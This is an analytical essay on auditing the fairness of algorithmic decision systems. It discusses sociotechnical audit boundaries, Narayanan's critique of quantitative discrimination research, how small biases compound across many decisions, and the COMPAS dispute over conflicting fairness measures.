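The remedy comes from Madeleine Akrich, an anthropologist who studied why light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich used the word "script" for the expectations about use that designers build into a product. Selbst and colleagues want developers to write the script down, including the intended uses and the limits. An auditor therefore cannot treat a good result in one court as evidence about another until someone has checked that the second court follows the same script.

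### Formalism

The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Selbst and colleagues name three features of fairness that formulas leave out.

Fairness is partly procedural. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, and measuring outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. Fairness also depends on context, because people treat each other differently all the time, and only knowledge of a particular society shows which differences in treatment are wrongful. It is also contestable, because courts, legislatures and campaigns keep changing what counts as discrimination. A developer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that dispute, usually without disclosing it.

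A formula can also narrow the available choices. The teaching text gives the example of a lending model that can only accept or reject an application, whereas a loan officer might suggest a different kind of loan.

Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematical definitions of fairness. They draw on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of how one version of a new technology replaces its competitors. At first, each version answers a problem that some social group cares about. "Closure" comes when influential groups treat the problem as solved, which may happen because someone has redefined it to fit an existing solution. The danger is that developers agree that fairness means satisfying a formula, satisfy it, and move on, while the people subject to the tool never had a say.

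The remedy is to delay settling on a definition of fairness, by asking whose problem it solves and by leaving a way to dispute the result. A pretrial hearing, for example, could give the defence lawyer a formal chance to challenge a score if the data contain errors or the client's circumstances are unusual. An auditor can check whether such a procedure exists and whether lawyers use it, but not by querying the model.

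This trap overlaps with the failures of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe, but they are more optimistic. They think that stating the definition openly makes the dispute manageable, whereas Selbst and colleagues suspect that for some concepts no definition will stay fixed long enough for that.

### Ripple effects

A new tool can change the institution that adopts it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence in their courtroom. They may also behave differently after a year of seeing scores every day.

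The court's purposes can shift too. Lawyers recognise at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score used at sentencing bears mainly on incapacitation, the aim of keeping dangerous people locked up. Putting a number on that aim may lead courts to neglect the others, without anyone having decided that they should.

Some consequences of new technology recur often enough that researchers have named them, though nobody can foresee every one. In "reinforcement politics", a group uses new technology to strengthen its position. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when two hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians drew the machines into an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. "Reactivity" means that people change their behaviour when someone measures it. The questionnaire behind the reoffending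 score that ProPublica investigated asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who realises that the answer could affect the score has a reason to lie, and a model that assumes honest answers will then produce inaccurate scores.

Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" scenarios. In one scenario, a court adopts a tool to reduce jailing, but after an election a new government uses it to keep more people in jail. Auditors who test a tool only before its launch can't observe these effects, which is a reason to repeat the audit once people are used to the tool.

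### Solutionism

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best answer may involve no new technology. Analysts fall into it partly because they start with the model. If they work outwards from there to the data, then the judge, then the court, they may describe the system reasonably well, but they will never have asked whether to build the model at all.

To reduce pretrial detention, a court could presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent offence, and would then need no risk score for those defendants. Eligibility for Dutch welfare benefits is another doubtful case for machine learning, according to the teaching text. Dutch law lets officials depart from the usual criteria when someone's personal circumstances are compelling, and no developer can list such circumstances in advance.

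The remedy is to accept that the right conclusion is sometimes to shelve the project. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest working through the traps in reverse:

1. Is a technical tool appropriate here at all?
2. Will it change the setting in ways that alter the problem?
3. Can it accommodate what people mean by fairness, including their right to dispute it?
4. Do its assumptions match the place where people will use it?
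5. Does the analysis include the people whose decisions affect the outcome?

An auditor usually arrives after someone has built and bought the tool, and sometimes a statute requires the tool, as Pennsylvania's does for risk assessment at sentencing. The first question is then whether to keep the tool or, where a statute requires it, whether to tell the legislature that the requirement is a mistake, though few audit contracts provide for that advice.

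*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to several subfields of AI outside fairness research and finds all of them at risk of formalism. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) extends the argument to an audit of a public employment agency, using records from the whole recruitment process to estimate what a test of the model alone would miss.

### Where the boundary should stop

Once the audit's boundary includes the judge, it is hard to justify excluding anyone else. The judge can detain only people whom the police have arrested and prosecutors have charged. Arrests depend on patrols, which depend on budgets and politics, and crime itself depends partly on poverty. An auditor could never finish tracing all of these influences.

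Selbst and colleagues recognize this problem, calling designing for every social contingency "an overwhelming and impossible task" and accepting that a boundary around the entire network would lose the benefits of abstraction. But their rule sets a minimum and no maximum for what to include, and it doesn't specify which social element to choose. An auditor could add the judge, satisfy the rule and still miss a disparity that begins with the prosecutors.

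Part of the difficulty is that "social context" is a loose term. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) complain in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* that researchers use it interchangeably with phrases such as "complex social reality" and "the broader context", without specifying what any of them includes. They propose to describe society as a complex adaptive system with three kinds of element. Agents are the people and organisations that act, precepts are the beliefs, needs and goals that drive them, and artifacts are what their actions produce, from laws to software. Artifacts in turn influence precepts, which creates feedback loops. To find out which loops matter, developers would work with the affected community to map what each party thinks causes the problem.

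This gives an auditor a vocabulary but doesn't limit what the audit should cover. Martin and colleagues want to include the beliefs of everyone who funds, builds, uses or is affected by a product. They admit that extending the boundary this far is "a daunting task" and suggest starting with the company's own product development process.

More recent work makes more progress by starting from the purpose of the analysis. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) object to abstraction only when it is ungrounded, meaning that it leaves out details the analysis needs to meet its stated goal or to avoid putting some people at a disadvantage. In *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026) require an audit to begin with one specific application instead of everything a system could do. The auditor then observes people at work in that setting and reads the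 system's documentation to learn how they produce the inputs and use the outputs.

Selbst and colleagues demand that a designer identify the exact decision a fairness criterion applies to. Together with the previous point, this suggests a usable rule for where to stop widening an audit. The auditor states the claim, then includes whatever could plausibly make it false. For a claim about how the tool flags defendants, the tool and its data may be enough. For a claim about detention rates among people who appear in court, the auditor also needs to include the judge. For a claim that the city's justice system treats two groups fairly, the auditor needs to include arrests and charging as well. Broader claims require wider audits, and an auditor who can't carry out the wider study can make a smaller claim.

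### Who draws it

A rule that ties the audit's boundary to the claim lets whoever words the claim decide what the audit covers. The vendor in the example could promise only equal flag rates, keep the promise, and let buyers assume the rest.

Systems theorists faced this problem long before AI audits existed. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds describe boundary critique, a method for examining what an analysis takes into account and whose concerns it leaves out. i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) explains that choosing a boundary for practical action is a question of legitimacy, not validity. An expert can show that a boundary leaves out the families of detained people, but an accountable process should decide whether to include them. That process can work properly only once everyone can see what the analyst has left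 out.

Selbst and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They worry that researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to the groups they already know, and want designers to choose deliberately whom to consult. But they leave that choice to the designer. Boundary critique is more demanding because it treats the expert's choice as one proposal among several.

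Involving more people in an audit can make it harder to tell who is responsible when it goes wrong, which is fairly clear in a narrow audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 works on audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system fit together and into their surroundings. About two-thirds describe several parties sharing the oversight, with an average of three different auditor roles in each, but who leads the process and answers for the result often remains unstated.

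### Whether anyone can analyse so wide a system

Some systems may be too complicated for anyone to model well enough to know whether a tool will help. Selbst and colleagues argue that this is a reason to resist the tool, especially where the stakes are as high as in criminal justice. They say that approximations made without enough information are as likely to make things worse as better.

Complexity can't by itself decide whether a court should use a tool, because a court without the tool is just as complicated. Nobody has shown that the court without it is fair, either. Selbst and colleagues themselves describe the unaided judgements of judges and probation officers as riddled with potential for bias, and they tell designers to compare a proposed tool with the existing human process.

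The objection from complexity is strong against predicting what a tool will do in a new setting, but much weaker against measuring what has happened where people already use it. An auditor can use court records to count whom a court detains, without the theory of policing, poverty and local politics that may be needed to explain why it detains more people from one group. The table with the 24% and 15% rates, for example, covers a sociotechnical system and needs no model of how the judge makes decisions.

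Davis and colleagues point to aviation as an industry that audits whole systems. Such audits date from the 1960s, and regulators require them for all aircraft. One principle of these audits is that faults arising from the whole system require testing the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Incident analyses attributed the crashes to control software that the company had updated without adequate review and to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. Aviation shows that auditing software and the people who use it together can be practical. The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees on what counts as a plane crash, while there is less agreement on what counts as unfairness in an AI system.

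In AI, this kind of audit is still rare and is more often proposed than carried out. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and included 58 in their review, 65.5% of which propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. They also cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI concern the model and only 3% concern the full system. Some auditors claim the wider scope but don't audit the wider system. One study in the review is presented as an audit of systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but reports only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity.

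### What tests of single parts can still do

Auditors can't avoid the wide boundary by testing each part separately and adding up the results, because every part can pass while the whole process fails. If a screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 and the interviewers who see its recommendations also have a ratio of 0.85, each passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails.

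Computer scientists have proved more general results of this kind. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studied decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. It found that a process can be unfair even when every stage is fair, though it also identified conditions under which fair stages do make a fair process. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that parts that look unfair in isolation can also combine into a fair system.

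Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) show in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that a process with only two stages can be unfair to any degree, even if each stage treats similar people similarly. Suppose a company hires equally able people from groups A and B at the same rate, but puts the hires from group B on teams that each already have a star. If it then promotes the best performer on every team, nobody from group B gets promoted, although the promotion rule is the same for everyone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the people who design one stage must take account of the others, although they can leave some freedom for later stages.

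So good component tests can't establish that a system is fair. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) agree that only a decision system can be fair or unfair, but they still give these tests a specific role. They divide the work between the person who builds the prediction and the person who acts on it.

Their example is a bank that lends when the expected profit is positive. If it earns 10 on a repaid loan, loses 40 on a default and could earn nothing by using the money elsewhere, it should lend to anyone whose probability of repayment is above 40 ÷ (10 + 40), or 80%. If a higher interest rate raises the profit to 20, the threshold falls to 40 ÷ (20 + 40), or about 67%. The model is the same in both cases, but the share of each group that qualifies may be quite different. Only the bank knows which threshold it will use, so the bank must choose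 the fairness measure and take responsibility for the result. The modeller must give the bank a sound prediction and the information it needs to check for fairness.

Some philosophers argue that a model can be unfair on its own. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) propose that a model is unjust if its developers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. They mention exam invigilation software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. They consider this gap in performance unjust, whatever decisions follow from it.

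They also give reasons not to audit everything as part of the wider system. People often justify a decision by the prediction behind it, and that reasoning is circular if they have judged the prediction by the decisions it leads to. Engineers who adjust a model until society's outcomes look right to them may also bypass the democratic process.

This is a good objection to the idea of a category error, because a component can have flaws of its own, just as a brick can be cracked even though it can't be roomy. It is a weaker objection to looking beyond the tool, because an auditor who applies Lazar and Stone's principle has to know which groups a society disadvantages, and the model's inputs and outputs don't contain that information. Lazar and Stone also grant that just outcomes and procedures matter more than just predictions. In the bank example, a modeller who doesn't know which threshold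 the bank will choose can follow their practical advice and test the model across a range of reasonable ones.

Component tests also help to locate a fault. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) describes social and technical components as "equally involved" in discrimination, but how much each contributes varies from case to case. The bias in the health-cost score came largely from the choice of target. In the courtroom example, the tool flags both groups equally, so the nine-point gap arises when the judge decides whom to release. A court that knew only the detention rates might replace the software without closing the gap.

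Even then the auditor would not know the reason. The judge may be harsher on group A, or the tool may wrongly flag more people in group B and the judge may be correcting it. To find out, the auditor would have to check how many released defendants in each group later missed court, and ask the judge.

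## The case that numbers tend to hide discrimination

In the public lecture *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, Narayanan (2022) argued that researchers mostly use quantitative methods to justify the status quo, and that these methods currently "do more harm than good". He is a computer scientist at Princeton and co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. His criticism would apply even if researchers redrew the boundary that Selbst and colleagues mainly object to.

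Narayanan thinks his colleagues have good reason to dismiss the complaint that numbers can't capture human experience. They already know that every model simplifies, so a critic has to show which models mislead and how. Narayanan lists seven limitations.

| Limitation | What Narayanan means |
|---|---|
| Choice of null hypothesis | Researchers assume there is no discrimination until someone proves it |
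| Snapshot datasets | Data from one system at one moment omit what happened to people earlier |
| Data provided by the company | The organisation under suspicion often decides what to record and release |
| Explaining away discrimination | Researchers control for differences that discrimination helped to cause |
| Wrong locus of intervention | The findings suggest correcting the people who lose out, not the institution |
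| The objectivity illusion | A typical paper depends on at least 10 to 20 subjective choices, each of which could change the result |
| Performativity | Policymakers come to define discrimination as whatever researchers can measure |

### The burden of proof

When Narayanan spoke, about 1% of Fortune 500 chief executives were Black. A quantitative researcher is not supposed to infer discrimination from that figure alone, because the null hypothesis, the assumption a researcher keeps until the evidence rules it out, is almost always that there was no discrimination. Narayanan replies that researchers chose this default and could choose another. He compares it to how scientists described the evidence when the first Covid variants appeared. Some said they had no evidence that vaccines worked against the variants, while others said they had no evidence that vaccines worked any less well. Both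 statements were true, but they implied opposite advice for the public.

The choice of default can decide the result of an audit. With 100 applicants per group, the invented hiring tool passes if the auditor presumes that it meets the 0.8 threshold, because its interval extends above 0.8. It fails on the same data if the auditor presumes that it falls short, because most of the interval is below 0.8 and the auditor can't reject that presumption.

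Reversing the default would also remove the reward for handing over little data, since a company with a wide interval would fail. But it would be hard on small employers, because even a tool that recommended exactly half of each group would need about 155 applicants per group for its whole interval to lie above 0.8.

Narayanan admires the compromise in US employment law, which shifts the burden between plaintiff and employer, so that an employer may have to justify a disparity before anyone has proved its cause. The plaintiff's final task, finding a less discriminatory alternative, is difficult when the practice is an algorithm. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that plaintiffs could once propose a different strength or aptitude test at little cost, whereas building an alternative to a model with hundreds of variables takes a lot of data. *The Legal Duty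 to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to look for the alternative themselves. Numbers alone won't settle whether a company has looked hard enough. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that any definition of such an alternative has to rely partly on a standard of reasonableness.

A presumption of discrimination can also be wrong. Under such a presumption, Berkeley's nine-point gap in admissions in 1973 would have counted against the university until someone produced the figures for each department. Under a burden-shifting rule, the university could have produced them, and the dispute would then have been about whether they were a sufficient answer.

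### Explanations that stop too early

The departments women applied to account for much of Berkeley's gap, but that doesn't explain why women applied to the more competitive ones. Narayanan thinks researchers tend to stop at this point. His main example is a 2018 study of Uber drivers, which several Uber employees co-wrote. It found that women earned 7% less per hour than men, and attributed the gap to where women drove, their having less experience on the platform and their slower driving. It found no discrimination by riders or by Uber's algorithm.

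The same paper mentions in passing that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform. Narayanan asks why it spends 71 pages on the 7% gap and almost nothing on this difference in departures. If harassment drives women away, it also shortens their average experience, so experience is no longer an innocent explanation for the gap. The study's findings also suggest an odd remedy, that women should drive faster.

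Narayanan shows that the study couldn't rule out discrimination by Uber's riders, because it lacked the records, such as harassment complaints, needed to determine why women left. He doesn't show that riders did discriminate, since he has no data on how many women left because of harassment, and some surely left for other reasons.

Economists call a variable a "bad control" when it is itself affected by discrimination, so that controlling for it can hide that discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer, so a researcher who controlled for education would have found no discrimination. But the diploma was irrelevant to the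 work, and Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools.

Even experiments that find discrimination can understate it. In a well-known study that Narayanan cites, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with identical CVs and Black-sounding names. Because the CVs also had identical neighbourhoods, the result would not capture employers' rejection of people from the "wrong part of town".

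Companies can also shape the findings by choosing which data to release. When critics asked technology firms how many women and minority engineers they employed, the firms published figures for their whole workforce, which did not show who held the best-paid jobs. Narayanan says researchers rarely resist, because they usually choose questions to suit the data they can get. He admits he nearly did the same when Uber invited him to study the privacy risks in its trip data. He realised only later that the company wanted a reason to withhold the data from regulators.

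### How small biases compound

Narayanan's boldest claim is that discrimination could account for the whole shortage of Black chief executives and still be practically invisible to quantitative methods. The workforce of the companies in question is about 7% Black, so the share falls sevenfold between the workforce and the top job. He imagines that reaching the top takes 20 years of good quarterly reviews, which makes 80 reviews, and that managers slightly favour white employees in each. If every review multiplies the advantage by 1.025, the total is

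1.025^80 ≈ 7.2

With half-yearly reviews, a 5% bias has about the same effect (1.05^40 ≈ 7.0). Narayanan estimates that a researcher would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect the 2.5% bias with any confidence.

The arithmetic is right, but it requires more than slightly higher ratings. If each of an employee's scores is 2.5% higher, their average after 20 years is also 2.5% higher, not seven times higher. The advantage multiplies only if employees must pass each review to stay in the running. Suppose white employees pass each review 95% of the time and Black employees 92.7% of the time. Of 10,000 entrants from each group, about 165 white and 23 Black employees pass all 80 reviews. At any one review the impact ratio is 0.976, well above four-fifths. The cumulative ratio drops below four-fifths at the tenth review and ends at 0.14.

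The bias needed at each gate depends heavily on how many gates there are. If six promotions decided who reached the top, each would have to favour white candidates by about 38% to produce the same sevenfold gap, and a bias that large is much easier to find. Narayanan would answer that colleagues judge each other every day, so the steps are smaller and more numerous. That is plausible for slights and favours, but less so for decisions that end someone's chances.

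Simulations of gender bias in promotion give the idea qualified support. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, compared several proposed explanations for why so few women are in top management, and found that a bonus for men in performance evaluations had the strongest effect. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated a much-cited earlier simulation and found that its result required decades of promotion cycles, a constant gap in ratings, and a low rate of departures unrelated to performance. The bias had less effect when departures depended more on performance.

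A large employer, or an auditor with access to its files, could have enough data to detect the gap in Narayanan's example. With the pass rates above and a workforce that is 7% Black, a standard calculation shows that about 15,000 reviews would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A company with 10,000 employees produces 40,000 quarterly reviews a year. More than 15,000 would be needed in practice, because several reviews of one person are not independent evidence, and someone would still have to show that the gap came from bias and not from performance. Benson, Li and Shue looked for gender bias in one firm's own records. Lower ratings for "potential" accounted for 30–50% of the gap in promotions between men and women, although women went on to outperform men with the same rating.

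In a later version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues also measured compounding directly, using an "iterated audit" that follows discrimination from one decision to the next. They sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms that earlier research had found to be especially discriminatory. Among applicants with no work experience, those with white-sounding names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Among those with some experience, the gap was only 4 points. But experience raised the chance of a callback by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round of hiring had left Black applicants with less of it. Once the researchers counted this effect, total discrimination in the second round was about twice what the usual comparison of identical CVs would have shown.

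Their second experiment used a language model to write recommendation letters for matching CVs with male or female names. When candidates had the letters written for their own gender, hiring managers assigned men a 21% higher wage than women. When women had the letters written for men, the gap was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who tested only the managers would have missed almost all of the discrimination.

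Both experiments support Narayanan's point about snapshots, because the bias entered before the decision that an ordinary test examines. But they count against his claim that quantitative methods can't detect such bias. The first also casts doubt on his constant figure of 2.5%, because the bias it found was large at the start of a career and smaller later.

### When a passed audit gives cover

Narayanan worries that performativity allows arbitrary tools to pass scrutiny. He describes hiring tools that score applicants from a short video, and an experiment in which adding a bookshelf to the background changed the score. He calls such tools "elaborate random number generators". In his experience, regulators mainly ask whether the tools select one group less often than another. A true random number generator would do well on that test, because it would recommend every group at about the same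 rate, and its impact ratio would tend towards 1.0 in a large enough sample. Applicants would still be rejected by chance, with no explanation and no way to do better next time.

Ragnedda and Ruiu call a related danger "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, auditors check the model against the target, and the choice returns to the public with the authority of an audit. Nobody in this sequence needs to intend any deception. They propose adding a "power test" to existing audits and impact assessments, with four questions:

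1. Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without AI?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and could the institution switch supplier or shut the system down?
3. Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and the work of appealing against them?
4. Who can contest a decision, reach a responsible person and obtain a remedy in time?

One objection is that auditors have no mandate to make policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree, but say the test only reveals policy choices that someone has already made. Their answer is convincing for the first half of each question, which an auditor can settle from documents and interviews. It is less convincing when the auditor has to judge whether the answers are good enough, because the test includes no standard for passing.

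ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes the strongest version of the charge, that audits deliver "legitimacy without justice". It argues that the client's interests influence which metrics an auditor picks, that the metrics leave out the setting, and that the finished report serves as a defence against further scrutiny. Yet one of the post's own proposals relies on a metric. It would require a written justification before anyone deploys a system whose false positive rate is more than 20% higher for one group, a burden-shifting rule much like the one Narayanan admires.

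People who build and study audits share some of this concern. Hartmann and colleagues propose a query-saving method but warn that companies might use it to audit only the metrics on which they do well. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that a loosely designed standard can contribute to "audit washing" by lending credibility to audits that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

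Some audits have led to recourse or sanctions, so audits aren't all just for show. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes external audits of an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants. The agency gave the auditors data and documents, the audits revealed a discriminatory effect, and the people affected obtained recourse. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats Birhane and colleagues' warning that audits can reinforce existing imbalances of power, but also cites their evidence that audits outside academia often lead to sanctions, such as a British fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. These cases show that an audit can have consequences when someone has the power to act on it, but not how often that happens.

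### What Narayanan would keep

Narayanan himself says that numbers gave ProPublica's investigation its force. Others had already said that risk scores treated Black defendants unfairly, but ProPublica had data, and its findings started a field of research and reached policymakers. He also recognizes that his compounding argument uses mathematics to criticize quantitative methods. He says that "almost none" of the limitations are inherent in quantitative work, and that abandoning it would leave the field to less critical researchers and to companies.

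He wants researchers to spend more time building datasets that follow people for years, and to value plain description. His own team tried for two years to prove that websites discriminated between users, and failed. The team then counted the hidden trackers it had found, and that work helped persuade browser makers to restrict tracking. He also praises a study of why people in New York missed court dates for minor offences. Many couldn't understand the summons form, and a clearer form and text reminders sharply reduced missed appearances. The researchers used numbers throughout, but they looked for causes in the court's procedures as well as in the defendants' behaviour.

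Narayanan's claim that quantitative methods do more harm than good doesn't have much support. He gives telling examples of harm and several of benefit, but doesn't weigh them against each other. His narrower claim, that a finding of no discrimination often reflects the default assumption and the data, is much better supported.

### Which criticisms a wider boundary would meet

Widening the audit helps most with snapshots and compounding. An auditor who follows applicants from the first CV screen to promotion can multiply the selection rates at each stage and find a gap that isn't visible at any single stage. Including the institution also makes it easier to apply the remedy in the right place, as with the summons form. The power test would extend the audit to the system's purpose, so an auditor could at least report that a video-scoring tool has no evident connection to the job.

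Bohren and colleagues let the researcher decide how far back to go and which earlier decisions to include, but warn that a measure that includes everything will also count differences that discrimination didn't cause. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls for assessments of biased lending to include the effects on a family's wealth across generations. A bank's auditor could hardly measure those effects, and the bank is responsible for only part of them.

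Widening an audit doesn't settle the burden of proof, because an auditor of a whole court system also has to decide what to presume when the evidence is thin. It may make the auditor more dependent on the company, since a wider audit needs more of the company's records and staff time. It can also give the company more legitimacy. If the auditor was lenient, the company can deflect criticism more easily by saying that the audit covered its people and procedures as well as its software.

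## Who or what should choose the fairness measure

After settling the boundary, the sample and the burden of proof, an auditor still has to choose which fairness measure to report. Two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The best-documented case is COMPAS, the reoffending risk score that Northpointe sold and ProPublica investigated.

### The COMPAS dispute

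COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels scores of 5 or more as medium or high risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. Counting every score of 5 or more as a flag gives the following results for Black and white defendants.

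| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica concentrated on the defendants who were not rearrested. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group, or 45%, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who were rearrested, COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black defendants as low risk.

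Northpointe argued that COMPAS was unbiased because it satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a flag was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Police rearrested 63% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend, but maintained that the remaining errors fell unequally on the two groups.

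Both sides calculated correctly from the same dataset, but it has flaws. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that it contains too many reoffenders, which raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error inflates the share of flagged people who reoffended but has little effect on false positive rates. A more serious problem is that arrests are a poor record of crime. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, all the percentages above could be misleading.

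Criminal history doesn't fully explain the gap. Among people who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova also showed that Northpointe's finding and ProPublica's are linked arithmetically through precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the predicted trait, so predictive parity means equal precision. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags. For a group of N defendants, p is the base rate, v is the score's precision, and r is its recall.

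1. In this group, p × N defendants reoffend, and the score flags r × p × N of them.
2. These correct flags make up a share v of all flags, so there are (1 − v)/v false flags for each correct one. That makes r × p × N × (1 − v)/v false positives.
3. The other (1 − p) × N defendants do not reoffend. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate.

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

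Suppose precision and recall are both 0.6 in two groups of 100 people, but 50 people reoffend in group A and 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 12 ÷ 70 = 17% |

The score is equally precise for both groups and finds the same share of reoffenders in each, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in group B. The groups differ only in the first factor in the formula, p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B.

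In the Broward County data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting Black defendants' base rate into the formula, while keeping white defendants' precision and recall, raises the false positive rate by about 15 percentage points, from 23% to 38%. Recall is also higher for Black defendants, at 72% against 52%, and using their recall too raises the rate to 53%. Their slightly higher precision then lowers it to the actual 45%. The formula can't show why the base rates differ or how much of the difference comes from policing.

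Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have the trait in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait get the same average score in each group.
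- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the trait get the same average score in each group.

A short calculation shows why these conflict. Let y be the average score of people with the trait and x the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If the base rates differ, x can be the same in both groups only if y is 1, in which case x is 0 and every prediction is correct.

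All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can meet all three, but that score is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that any score that almost meets all three conditions must come close to one of these two exceptions.

The size of the conflict therefore depends on the base rates. If they were 50% and 48% in the example above, the false positive rates would be 40% and 37%, and many people would accept that difference. The theorem also applies to any method of assigning probabilities, so a court would still face the conflict if it asked a panel of judges to estimate the risks instead.

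Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan do not recommend which condition to give up. Chouldechova describes what each choice would mean for COMPAS. A court could keep precision equal and lower Black defendants' false positive rate to match white defendants', but the score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. It could keep precision and recall equal and accept unequal false positive rates. Or it could give up equal precision, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. Chouldechova thinks this last option may be best in some cases, but two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

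### What each error costs

The case for equal false positive rates is strongest when a flag leads to punishment. Suppose a court sentences flagged defendants to two years and everyone else to one, and the false positive rate is 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.23 for white defendants. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average Black defendant would serve about 2.6 months longer than the average white defendant, or 12 × (0.45 − 0.23). Chouldechova's general formula replaces the 12 months with the difference between the harsher and the milder penalty.

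Being flagged by a risk score can also help a person. US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment partly to direct efforts to reduce reoffending, and in that use the people who lose out are those it wrongly fails to flag. The fairness measure that best tracks harm to the person assessed therefore depends on the decision.

| Decision | If the system wrongly flags someone | If it wrongly passes someone over | Measure closest to the harm |
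|---|---|---|---|
| Interview an applicant | The employer spends time on a weak candidate | A capable person loses the chance of a job | False negative rate |
| Detain a defendant before trial | A harmless person goes to jail | A released defendant may hurt someone | False positive rate |
| Offer a patient extra nursing | The hospital spends money on someone who needs it less | A sick person goes without care | False negative rate |

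Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportionate hiring, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. If two groups really differed in risk, flagging both at the same rate would require a court to detain safer people from one group or release more dangerous people from the other.

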